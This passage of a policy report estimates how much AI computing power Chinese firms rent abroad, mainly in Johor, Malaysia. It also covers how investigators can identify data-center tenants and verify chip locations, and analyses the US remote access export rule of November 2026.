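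Some of the figures are for chips that may never arrive. The Institute for Progress made its forecast for 2027 before the remote access rule. The research firm SemiAnalysis also made its forecast before the rule, and had expected China's largest cloud companies to double their overseas leasing to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, according to ChinaTalk. That figure is for electrical power, which doesn't convert neatly into chips, because newer chips do more computing per watt and an ordinary data center also houses storage and general-purpose servers. Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing capacity planned for Southeast Asia in five-to-seven-year contracts, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and such reservations count toward forecasts years before the chips are installed.

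Some offshore chips are used to serve customers rather than to develop new models, and part of ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster would have been used this way. None of the estimates reliably separates the two uses, and a firm can switch a cluster from one to the other.

### Counting by owner, by location or by user

A map of China's compute based on ownership records would leave out most of the offshore pool. It would list the chips ByteDance rents under Aolani and the chips INF Tech rents under Indosat. American firms would be undercounted in the same way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud providers, so two of the world's leading AI developers would hardly appear in a count based on ownership alone.

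The estimated gap between American and Chinese compute depends partly on whether rented chips count. Counting only what each country owns, King projected that China would have less than 5 percent as much compute as the United States in 2026, a gap of more than 20 times. Rhodium credits Chinese firms with the chips they rent and puts the 2027 gap at 6 times. The two estimates also differ in date and method, so rentals explain only part of the difference.

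China's official statistics count compute by location, so they leave out the offshore pool. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper article, reports that a Chinese official put the country's AI computing capacity at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). This figure is hard to convert to H100-equivalents because the article omits the size of the numbers used in the calculations. It equals about 2.6 million H100-equivalents if they are 16-bit numbers, or 1.3 million if they are 8-bit numbers, on which an H100 is twice as fast. Both results are well below the 3.6 million inside China under the Institute for Progress estimate.

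Not all AI compute in Malaysia counts as Chinese. The Carnegie Endowment puts investment by the big American cloud companies in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion, and those companies have customers all over the world.

Diverted chips can be counted in the wrong country or in two countries at once. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, but when Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Epoch AI's conversion puts the missing 50,000 at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a tenth of the estimated offshore pool. These chips belong in the domestic total as smuggled chips if they are in China, but they may still be offshore compute if they are in a data center that Nvidia did not check. An analyst who adds an estimate of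 smuggling to an estimate of rentals could easily count them twice.

Counting by user avoids these errors, but it requires deciding who the user is. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) points to the borderline case of American-built infrastructure abroad that helps Chinese models spread. If an Indonesian bank runs Alibaba's Qwen on a server rented from an American company, the model is Chinese but no Chinese firm is using the chips, so this is not offshore compute. It would be offshore compute if Alibaba ran Qwen for the same bank on chips that Alibaba rented in Johor. The two servers might be in the same building, and an outsider would have trouble telling them apart.

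### ByteDance's Malaysian plan as a share of the pool

ByteDance and Aolani planned 36,000 B200 chips for Malaysia in March 2026. Converted by TPP, these would equal about 82,000 H100-equivalents, which is 7 percent of an offshore pool of 1.2 million or 8 percent of a pool of 1.0 million.

In its April count, ChinaTalk treats a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, slightly more than the ratio of their TPP scores. At that rate, the plan comes to 90,000 H100-equivalents, or 7.5 to 9 percent of the pool. Uncertainty about the pool's size affects this share much more than the choice of conversion does.

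Banks froze the loan for these chips in November 2026, so the percentage compares a plan with an existing stock. Few of the chips may ever have been in the pool, so subtracting 82,000 from it because of the freeze would be a mistake.

Two larger plans also failed. In early November, Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns. The chips would have provided between 100,000 H100-equivalents, if they were H100s, and about 227,000, if they were B200s. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied to BIS for permission to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a disclosure by the US House of Representatives on 19 November. BIS returned all the applications without action. Approval would have roughly doubled the offshore pool, and Chinese companies would have owned the added chips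 outright.

### Malaysia and its neighbors

Johor has by far the largest documented concentration. Epoch AI tracks overseas compute at sites linked to Chinese tenants, and ChinaTalk places roughly 94 percent of it at three sites in Johor, two belonging to DayOne and one to Bridge Data Centres. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on Batam. All other countries together therefore have less than 3 percent of the tracked total.

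Those percentages are probably more precise than the evidence supports. They cover only the sites that Epoch AI tracks, which likely leaves out deployments as small as a few hundred servers in someone else's building. They also depend on ChinaTalk's judgment that the tenants are likely Chinese, which outsiders can seldom confirm. It is safer to say that most of the offshore compute is in Malaysia, and most of that is in Johor.

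No published estimate seems to cover the rest of Malaysia separately. News reports often name Malaysia without saying where in the country the data center is, as with Aolani's H100 servers for ByteDance and the 300 servers that the engineers from Beijing used in 2025. Some of these servers may well be in Johor too.

The public evidence doesn't support an estimate of how much Chinese AI compute is in Singapore. Most of the compute that Chinese firms rent is in Southeast Asia, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI risk. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, cites the Financial Times' finding that both companies train models in Singapore, but doesn't give a number of chips. ChinaTalk's breakdown, however, implies that very little of the compute is in Singapore. One possible reason for the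 discrepancy is that many operators, such as Megaspeed, have their headquarters in Singapore but their chips in Malaysia, so reports about a "Singaporean" data center company can mislead readers about where the hardware is. Chinese firms may also rent parts of smaller or mixed sites in Singapore.

INF Tech's installation in Jakarta, at about 5,250 H100-equivalents, is the only sizable one in Indonesia with both a named Chinese tenant and a published number of chips. ByteDance was in talks over another 7,000 B200s, which would equal about 16,000 H100s. Oracle's site on Batam is probably larger than either, but Oracle is an American company with many customers, and it is unclear whether the lease it canceled with Tencent was for chips there.

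The evidence on Thailand is mostly about planned compute. GMI Cloud's $300 million loan was for chips that Tencent would use there. At the price per chip implied by the Aolani plan, the loan would buy about 4,300 B200s, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. There is no reliable figure for how much compute Chinese firms were using in Thailand when the remote access rule took effect.

### Japan, Europe and farther afield

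The largest reported deal outside Southeast Asia is in Japan. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That is about 34,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3 percent of China's AI compute abroad if all the chips are running.

80,000 Hours reports that ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, but does not give the cluster's size. Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, was looking for capacity in Europe in 2026. It was in talks with at least one data center about clusters of 8,000 or more chips, mainly for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, which relays a CNBC report. If they were B200s, 8,000 chips would be about 18,000 H100-equivalents. Talks are weaker evidence than a contract. These were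 under time pressure because Nvidia had reportedly told its data center customers not to let Chinese firms take up more than 49 percent of their capacity.

Outside Malaysia, the deals whose chip counts are known or can be worked out total about 83,000 H100-equivalents. They are in Indonesia, Thailand, Japan and Europe, where only Moonshot's part is counted. The total is about the size of ByteDance's plan with Aolani alone, and much of it may not be installed.

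| Place | Reported in use | Planned, sought or contracted |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Most of the 0.7 million H100-equivalents added in Johor and Batam, January–October 2026 (tenants likely Chinese) | 36,000 B200s for ByteDance (82,000 H100-equivalents) |
| Singapore | Training by Alibaba and ByteDance, reported in 2025; no volume | No figure |
| Indonesia | 2,304 chips for INF Tech (5,250); Oracle's Batam site, Chinese share unknown | 7,000 B200s for ByteDance (16,000) |
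| Thailand | No figure | Chips for Tencent (perhaps 10,000) |
| Japan | No confirmed figure | 15,000 B200s for Tencent (34,000) |
| Europe | ByteDance cluster in Norway; no volume | 8,000 or more chips for Moonshot (perhaps 18,000) |
| United States | ByteDance rentals from Oracle; no volume | No figure |

Chinese firms have also rented chips inside the United States. TweakTown's *Loophole* relays an older report by The Information that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips there from Oracle and that China Telecom was making similar arrangements with other providers. These chips also count as offshore compute, but no neutral state is involved. In late November 2026, ChinaTalk read the remote access rule as not covering data centers inside the United States and expected BIS to clarify this. If the gap stayed open, some work could move from Johor to the United States.

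There is less evidence for the Gulf, Brazil and Australia. The Financial Times reported growing Chinese access in the Middle East in 2025 despite the restrictive US licenses. In November 2026, BIS began requiring chip export licenses for five countries, of which only Brazil is outside Southeast Asia. BIS chose them because of the risk of diversion, so Brazil's inclusion does not show that Chinese firms rent much compute there. If Epoch AI's tracking is roughly right, the pools in all three places are small compared with Johor's.

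The autumn estimates may overstate how much compute Chinese firms were actually using in early December 2026, even though the chips were still in Johor. In the weeks after the rule took effect on 19 November, Bloomberg reported spare computing capacity in the region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Lin explains in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that BIS guidance of 1 December gave some operators already serving Chinese customers until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission to continue.

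## Can outsiders tell which data centers serve Chinese firms?

Outsiders can find a large data center and often work out that it holds advanced AI chips, but they rarely have proof of who rents the chips. They know even less about what the tenant is running.

Some outsiders can identify a data center's Chinese tenants much more easily than others. Operators, banks and suppliers have the best evidence, in their contracts, loan documents and payment records. American courts and agencies can force many of these companies to hand over documents, while host governments have only recently started to ask for them. Researchers rely mostly on leaks, public filings and trade records. Other foreign governments have only these sources and what their intelligence services learn.

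| What an observer wants to know | What can reveal it | Who has the evidence | How good it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a data center exists | Satellite images, planning and land records | Almost anyone | Good for large sites |
| Whether it holds advanced chips | Sales and customs records, power use, site visits | Suppliers, customs officials, the operator | Fair; records show deliveries better than current stock |
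| Who rents the chips | Contracts, customer checks, loans, payments | The operator, the tenant, lenders, sometimes Nvidia | Good for those companies, poor for everyone else |
| What the tenant is running | The tenant's own records, network traffic, patterns of chip use | The tenant, and in part the operator | Poor for anyone but the tenant |

### Buildings and chips

A data center that can train frontier models is hard to hide. It needs a lot of cooling and electrical equipment, and satellite images can show its growth from month to month. Developers also create records when they buy land, seek planning permission and apply for a grid connection. For example, stock exchange filings by the Malaysian developer Crescendo Corp showed that a company it described as a Megaspeed subsidiary was buying 52.54 acres in Johor, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer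 Megaspeed's unit*. Megaspeed planned to build a data center there.

Satellite images cannot show what is in the racks. Power use offers a clue, since AI servers need far more electricity than ordinary ones, but Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* says it is virtually impossible to work out an accurate chip count from power alone. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000 watts, though actual draw can differ. At those ratings, ten megawatts would run about 14,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s, and the B200s would have about 60 percent more computing power in total. An analyst would also have to subtract the electricity used for cooling, storage and networking.

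Sales and customs records are more specific. The shipment records that the New York Times examined show the supplier, Aivres, and the value of its shipments to Southeast Asia. Such records show that a delivery took place, but the chips may have moved since. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate the effectiveness of document checks as low because companies can forge papers or hide behind complicated ownership. BIS's export filings add up shipments over time and don't show how many chips are at a site now.

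Site visits are much better, but dishonest operators can stage them. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors therefore have to check that the machines run and that the people showing them are who they claim to be.

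### Tenants and their work

An operator knows the name on its contract, but this may be the name of a local company that a Chinese developer set up, like the Kuala Lumpur entity in the 2025 hard-drive case. Know-your-customer checks can trace such a company to its owners through corporate filings. Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks as moderately effective and point out that they work as a screen before a sale, not as continuing surveillance. (Since November 2026 US law has required operators to look more closely at large customers.)

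Payments may be more revealing, because a large rent prepayment leaves records at several banks. Network traffic is weaker evidence. An operator can see data going to an address in China, but a tenant can route it through an office in Singapore first. Data can also arrive without crossing the operator's international connection, as the 80 terabytes brought to Malaysia by suitcase did.

It is harder to tell training from inference. A large training run tends to keep thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, while demand for a chatbot rises and falls during the day. An operator that monitors its machines could probably make a good guess from this difference, unless the tenant mixes the two kinds of work. An outside observer would not normally have the monitoring data.

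Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much capacity a cloud provider has given each customer, and rate this as moderately effective. An audit could show that a customer had enough chips for a frontier training run, but not that it had started one. They give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business. Alibaba, for example, both develops models and sells cloud services, so either use would fit its business.

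### What Malaysia knows

Malaysia hosts most of the offshore compute that researchers have located, but its government cannot list the data centers' tenants or even the chips' importers. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari Abdul Ghani, the minister of investment, trade and industry, told parliament on 1 December 2026. He had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysian officials wanted the list to register the importers and watch for onward shipments.

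Malaysia had little reason to collect this information earlier. In June 2025 it did not treat servers with AI chips as controlled goods, and its trade ministry said data centers were free to make their own commercial decisions (Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used*, 2025). The following month it began requiring permits, but only for high-performance US chips leaving or passing through the country. In November 2026, companies could still import chips without a permit (The Korea Times, *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*, 2026).

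The ministry did not have details of operators' Chinese customers either. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, explains in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* that operators previously did not have to disclose their customers, and that most were bound by confidentiality agreements. Colocation operators may not know who the final user is themselves.

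Johari's remark is still a little surprising, because journalists had named an important importer. Using trade records, the New York Times found that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025. The host government did not have a usable list, perhaps because the ministry had scattered customs entries but no reliable way to tell AI chips from other computer equipment.

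The government plans to require disclosure through a Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill, which it expects to bring to parliament in 2027. According to Tom's Hardware, operators would have to report:

- the number of AI chips they import
- their power consumption
- the locations of their facilities
- the identities of operators and "hyperscale" customers, meaning the largest buyers of computing capacity

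The government would monitor a data center throughout its life, rather than examine it only when approving the project. Operators would also have to pay for all the electricity they reserve, even if they don't use it. This would make it more expensive to rent an empty hall and pretend that smuggled chips were running there.

The bill would help most with finding the chips. It might not expose a Chinese firm renting through a smaller cloud company, since that firm might not be the operator's direct customer or count as hyperscale. Johari has limited the disclosure requirement to chips under US export controls. He has not said whether operators would have to report chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites. Malaysia had approved 117 data center projects by November 2026, and 55 were operating, so inspectors would have many sites to cover. Johari offered to tell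 US officials, on request, which facilities hold particular chips.

### Singapore's 22 percent

In the quarter ending in October 2024, Nvidia billed about 22 percent of its sales to Singapore. Singapore's government told its parliament in February 2025 that products physically delivered there made up about 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Billing and delivery locations differ because large companies often buy through a regional office in Singapore and have the goods delivered elsewhere, which is usually legal and routine. Mapping Nvidia's chips by billing address would therefore have placed more than twenty times as many in Singapore as were delivered there.

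Delivery records also don't always show where chips end up. In March 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in cases that local media linked to Nvidia chips. The government said that the servers involved had gone from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, but that it did not know their final destination.

### Megaspeed

The investigation of Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to find out where chips are and who uses them, even after several inspections. Nvidia's site checks did not account for about 50,000 of the chips Megaspeed had imported. Megaspeed could have smuggled them to China, put them in storage or kept them at a site that Nvidia did not check.

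US authorities have been investigating possible diversion since 2024. They say Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that several inspections and reviews by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia over the previous six months had found no evidence of illicit transfers.

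Malaysia's account is hard to reconcile with Megaspeed's statement. On 10 November 2026 Johari said that Malaysia had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix and that nobody had given his ministry evidence of a violation of Malaysian law. Three days later the ministry announced that it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix's chips had left the country, and that the company "has never been cleared". Megaspeed's statement could still be true, because an inspection can find no violation without clearing the company. The Business Times asked the ministry whether it had made the visits and what it had found, but received no answer before publication.

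On 23 November, the United States put seven companies on the Entity List, including Megaspeed and Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* cites a person familiar with the deal who said Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion to reserve computing capacity in Southeast Asia. If the source is right, this is strong evidence that Alibaba rented on a large scale, but it does not show which chips Alibaba was using or in which buildings. YTL called the reports about its Johor site "speculative and unsubstantiated", according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips*.

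The alleged diversion was still unproven as of early December 2026, despite the listing. The Commerce Department cited a "significant risk" that Apex was involved, or could become involved, in smuggling. Alibaba called the listing erroneous and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* notes that it was unclear what findings had led to the decision.

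The governments investigating Megaspeed had trouble sharing information too. US and Singaporean law enforcement visited the company together in 2025. But Singapore said in November 2026 that it had received only "limited" American help with its investigation of AI chip deals, despite repeated requests to the FBI and the Justice Department. Megaspeed has since announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. An independent count would help show whether chips are missing, but investigators would still need the rental contracts to know who used the rest.

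### Chip location verification

A chip could help to verify its own location. In the usual proposal, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message over the internet. The chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the landmark measures how long the exchange takes. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the response time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark:

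maximum distance = signal speed × response time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 kilometers of fiber between the two endpoints. If a chip responds to a landmark server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is probably no more than 200 kilometers away. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds over fiber. Congestion and indirect routes add delay, so they can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

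Landmarks in several places narrow the area where a chip could be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a method that compares the chip's response times with past measurements to find its most likely location. Even so, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls such tracking "relatively low precision". It should be able to tell Malaysia from China, but would struggle to tell Johor from Singapore and could not reliably identify a particular building.

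The system's software and several dozen landmarks could cost less than $1 million over several years, according to an estimate cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Researchers have already demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026).

The main technical weakness of location verification is confirming which chip is responding. If a smuggler could extract a chip's secret key, they could move the chip to China and have another machine in Malaysia respond in its place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200s, this method matched a chip to its earlier measurements 98.8 percent of the time with one measurement, and every time with the better of two.

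Each test took about 2.9 seconds, so a chip that finished 1 percent faster than expected would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide the extra distance to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognize that speeding up a chip could defeat the check, and they want much larger trials before anyone relies on the method.

Congress was close to requiring some form of verification in early December 2026. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put the bill into the final annual defense package, which Congress had not yet passed. The text that a House committee approved in March, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems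 With the Chip Security Act*, gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the final text keeps that deadline, the checks might not be compulsory until December 2027.

Periodic audits would also satisfy the act, so it would not necessarily lead to timing-based checks. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that an operator with advance notice could move evidence before the auditors came. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), a Spanish-language summary of an MIT Technology Review report, adds that companies could give sworn statements instead. It describes location signals as the hardest option to evade and reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center in Washington, found them the cheapest.

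The chip industry opposed the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that compulsory tracking could make the chips easier to hack.

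On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring software. The software verifies which chips a company has and where they are, for use in Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. Fleet Intelligence then covered more than 100,000 chips. Even if all were B200s, 100,000 chips would equal only about 1 percent of the computing power that the main chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025.

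These tools should make diversion harder, but they do little to identify tenants. A chip in Johor that Alibaba rents would pass a location check because it is where its owner declared it to be. The House text would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. This could be more useful for finding offshore compute if the record were compulsory and listed each chip's renter as well as its buyer.

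### Easy to visit, easy to re-let

Investigators can get into offshore sites far more easily than into sites in China, where American inspectors would need Beijing's cooperation and a US subpoena would have little effect. In Southeast Asia, inspectors have visited Megaspeed, landlords have shared information with lenders about its leases, and many operators need good relations with Nvidia and Washington to buy more chips. American investigators could therefore learn a lot about a data center there, though mostly after someone had given them a reason to suspect it.

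Outsiders can guess a data center's tenants more easily in China, where a large AI cluster almost certainly serves mainly Chinese firms, even if nobody outside knows which ones. A similar building in Johor, Malaysia, might serve ByteDance, an American company, a Malaysian bank, or all three. Outsiders are therefore more likely to misjudge who uses a data center in Malaysia, though they are more likely to overlook one in China entirely.

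Tenants can also change without any visible sign. In February 2026, Bridge Data Centres told its lenders it had reassigned 68.4 megawatts at one of its Malaysian sites from Megaspeed to another cloud company, Zenlayer. A satellite image would not have shown the change, and the public learned of it two months later from Bloomberg. Many more leases may change hands before 17 February 2027, when the temporary permission for some existing Chinese rentals ends, so a list of tenants from autumn 2026 could soon be badly out of date.

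A government that wanted to use force against Chinese compute in Malaysia would need recent evidence from inside the operator or its tenant. If it could get that evidence through the operator's cooperation or a legal order, it might also be able to get the operator to end the lease.

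## Can the United States cut off the access without force?

The United States can stop much of the future growth of China's offshore compute without force, and appeared to be doing so in late November 2026. It has less power over chips that are already running. Under the remote access rule, an operator that keeps serving large Chinese customers without a license risks losing its supply of American hardware, but someone in the host state still has to end the lease or turn off the servers.

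The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, four days after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released it. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule ("super intelligence" is the rule's term for AI). WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it applied before the public could comment. Comments close in mid-January 2027, and BIS may revise the text afterwards.

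### The limit of 12 million TPP

The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, is an end-use control, so the need for a license depends on what the buyer will do with the goods. Suppliers need a license to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data center outside the United States if they know that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP (the sum of the performance scores of all the chips involved) to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. None of the usual license exceptions apply.

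The National Law Review worked out how much hardware this allows. The last two rows of the table below use the same scores for INF Tech's cluster and ByteDance's plan with Aolani.

| Chips available to Chinese companies | Aggregate TPP | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 12.0 million | Just over |
| 334 B200s | 12.0 million | Just over |
| 4 racks of 72 B200s | 10.4 million | 86 percent |
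| 5 racks of 72 B200s | 13.0 million | 108 percent |
| INF Tech in Jakarta (2,304 B200s) | 82.9 million | 6.9 times |
| ByteDance's Malaysian plan (36,000 B200s) | 1,296 million | 108 times |

The new limit is low compared with earlier US policy. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. That much power can run about 14,000 H100s, nearly 19 times as many as the new limit allows. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. The new limit will also allow fewer chips as chips get faster, and 223 of Nvidia's B300s already exceed it.

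A cluster just under the limit could still train a useful model. DeepSeek's V3, a leading Chinese model when it came out in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train on H800s, which have the same peak arithmetic speed as H100s. A developer with 757 H100s could repeat that run in about five months (2.8 million ÷ 757 ≈ 3,700 hours, or 154 days) if nothing went wrong. The most advanced models of late 2026 need far more computing, so the limit seems low enough to keep a single site from training one.

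An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster among several connected buildings. BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites networked into a single pool. The rule's summary also refers to compute supplied to "companies", so the limit seems to apply to all of a data center's Chinese customers together. Ten start-ups renting 50 B200s each in the same building would then exceed it.

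BIS also relies on its reading of the 2023 headquarters requirement, section 744.23(a)(3), under which suppliers need a license if a Chinese company will use more than half of a data center's compute. BIS's statement of this test sets no minimum size. Each test catches some rentals that the other misses, as these invented examples show:

| Rental to one Chinese company | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half the compute? | License needed under either test? |
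|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of a data center's 1,000 B200s | No (10.8 million) | No | No |
| All of a data center's 300 B200s | No (10.8 million) | Yes | Yes |
| 5,000 of a data center's 20,000 B200s | Yes (180 million) | No | Yes |

Nvidia has reportedly told its data center customers that Chinese firms should take up no more than 49 percent of their capacity. A data center that follows this instruction would meet the 2023 test, but a large one could still be far over the new limit.

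### Ownership checks two layers deep

To sell racks to a Malaysian operator, a supplier such as the server assembler Aivres must now obtain enough information about the operator's know-your-customer checks to show BIS. Those checks must establish whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls the operator's customers. BIS wants to prevent Chinese companies from escaping the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary.

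If the operator refuses to answer, or doesn't know, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. The supplier has to resolve the doubt before it can go ahead with the sale, whereas before the rule it had some reason not to ask who would be using its servers. The rule is awkward for colocation landlords, who may not know who is renting computing power from their tenants.

The rule also covers indirect customers. According to Holland & Knight, BIS applies it to remote access by a company outside China that trains models for a Chinese firm, helps train them or provides models to one. A Singaporean AI company therefore couldn't rent a large cluster to train a model for Alibaba without creating a licensing problem for the cluster's supplier. Read literally, the rule might even cover a company that only sells a finished model to a Chinese bank.

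Suppliers also have a continuing duty to warn their customers. When a sale needs no license, they must tell the buyer that it will need one if it later rents more than the permitted amount of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). An operator that bought chips after 19 November 2026 will therefore find it hard to claim it didn't know the rule.

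### Five countries and the Emirates

The second part of the rule controls chips by destination. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not a Chinese company will use them. Exports to about 40 countries already required a license, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

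The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States, but the exporter must then file monthly reports. These include the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, and the product and number of units, according to a second analysis in the National Law Review (2026). If BIS collects and checks the reports properly, it will have a running record of American companies' chips in Southeast Asia, and license applications should cover most of the rest. The reporting system was still new in early December 2026, and BIS warned on its website that the instructions "may change".

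An American company still has to comply with the limit on serving Chinese customers. Oracle's suppliers would not need a license under the five-country requirement to send servers to its site on Batam, but they would need one if they knew the site would provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

The rule's summary doesn't mention the United Arab Emirates, but Holland & Knight says that exporters need a license to send chips there too, unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* includes a headline dated 10 July 2026 about easing controls on the Emirates. The most likely explanation is that the Emirates already had a separate arrangement, which the rule preserves. Either way, a Chinese company that lost its chips in Johor couldn't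 replace them by renting a similar cluster in Abu Dhabi, because section 744.24 applies there too.

A third part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have AI chips made at foreign factories. Without it, they might fill an offshore data center with chips of their own design.

### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS faces two legal disputes, one over whether it can control rentals at all and the other over what its 2023 rule meant.

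The first legal question is whether renting out a chip counts as transferring it or only as providing a service. Export law lets BIS restrict a "transfer (in-country)", which includes a change in how an item is used within the same foreign country. BIS can therefore argue that a Malaysian operator transfers its chips when it starts renting them to ByteDance, even though the chips don't move. Opponents can cite BIS's own 2009 opinion, which treated the provider as shipping nothing to its customer. WilmerHale says the rule appears to expand BIS's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, because it would regulate a service that foreign companies provide abroad.

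BIS's past support for the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly give it power over remote access, doesn't help its case that existing law already does. BIS could reply that wanting a clearer statute isn't an admission that the old one was insufficient. The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it had not become law by mid-November 2026. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

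The dispute over the 2023 rule matters more to operators with old contracts. BIS now says "for an entity" in that rule always included "on behalf of" one. On this reading, many of the rentals in Malaysia and Singapore involved violations from the start. Holland & Knight reports that BIS has advised companies to disclose any violations voluntarily.

The rule's wording allows BIS's reading, but few people seem to have understood it that way at the time. When BIS corrected the rule in 2024, Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* noted that the corrections did not discuss possible further controls on customers who rent computing power to develop large AI models. The law firm's wording suggests that it still considered this an open question. The National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had been there all along.

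An operator whose main customer is Chinese can apply for a license to continue, but its application might document a violation dating back to 2023. If it stays silent, it may be found out later and lose access to new chips. I expect large operators with American lenders to disclose and some smaller ones to stay silent, but this is a guess based on their incentives. There was no public evidence either way in early December 2026.

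### The halt in shipments and the blacklistings

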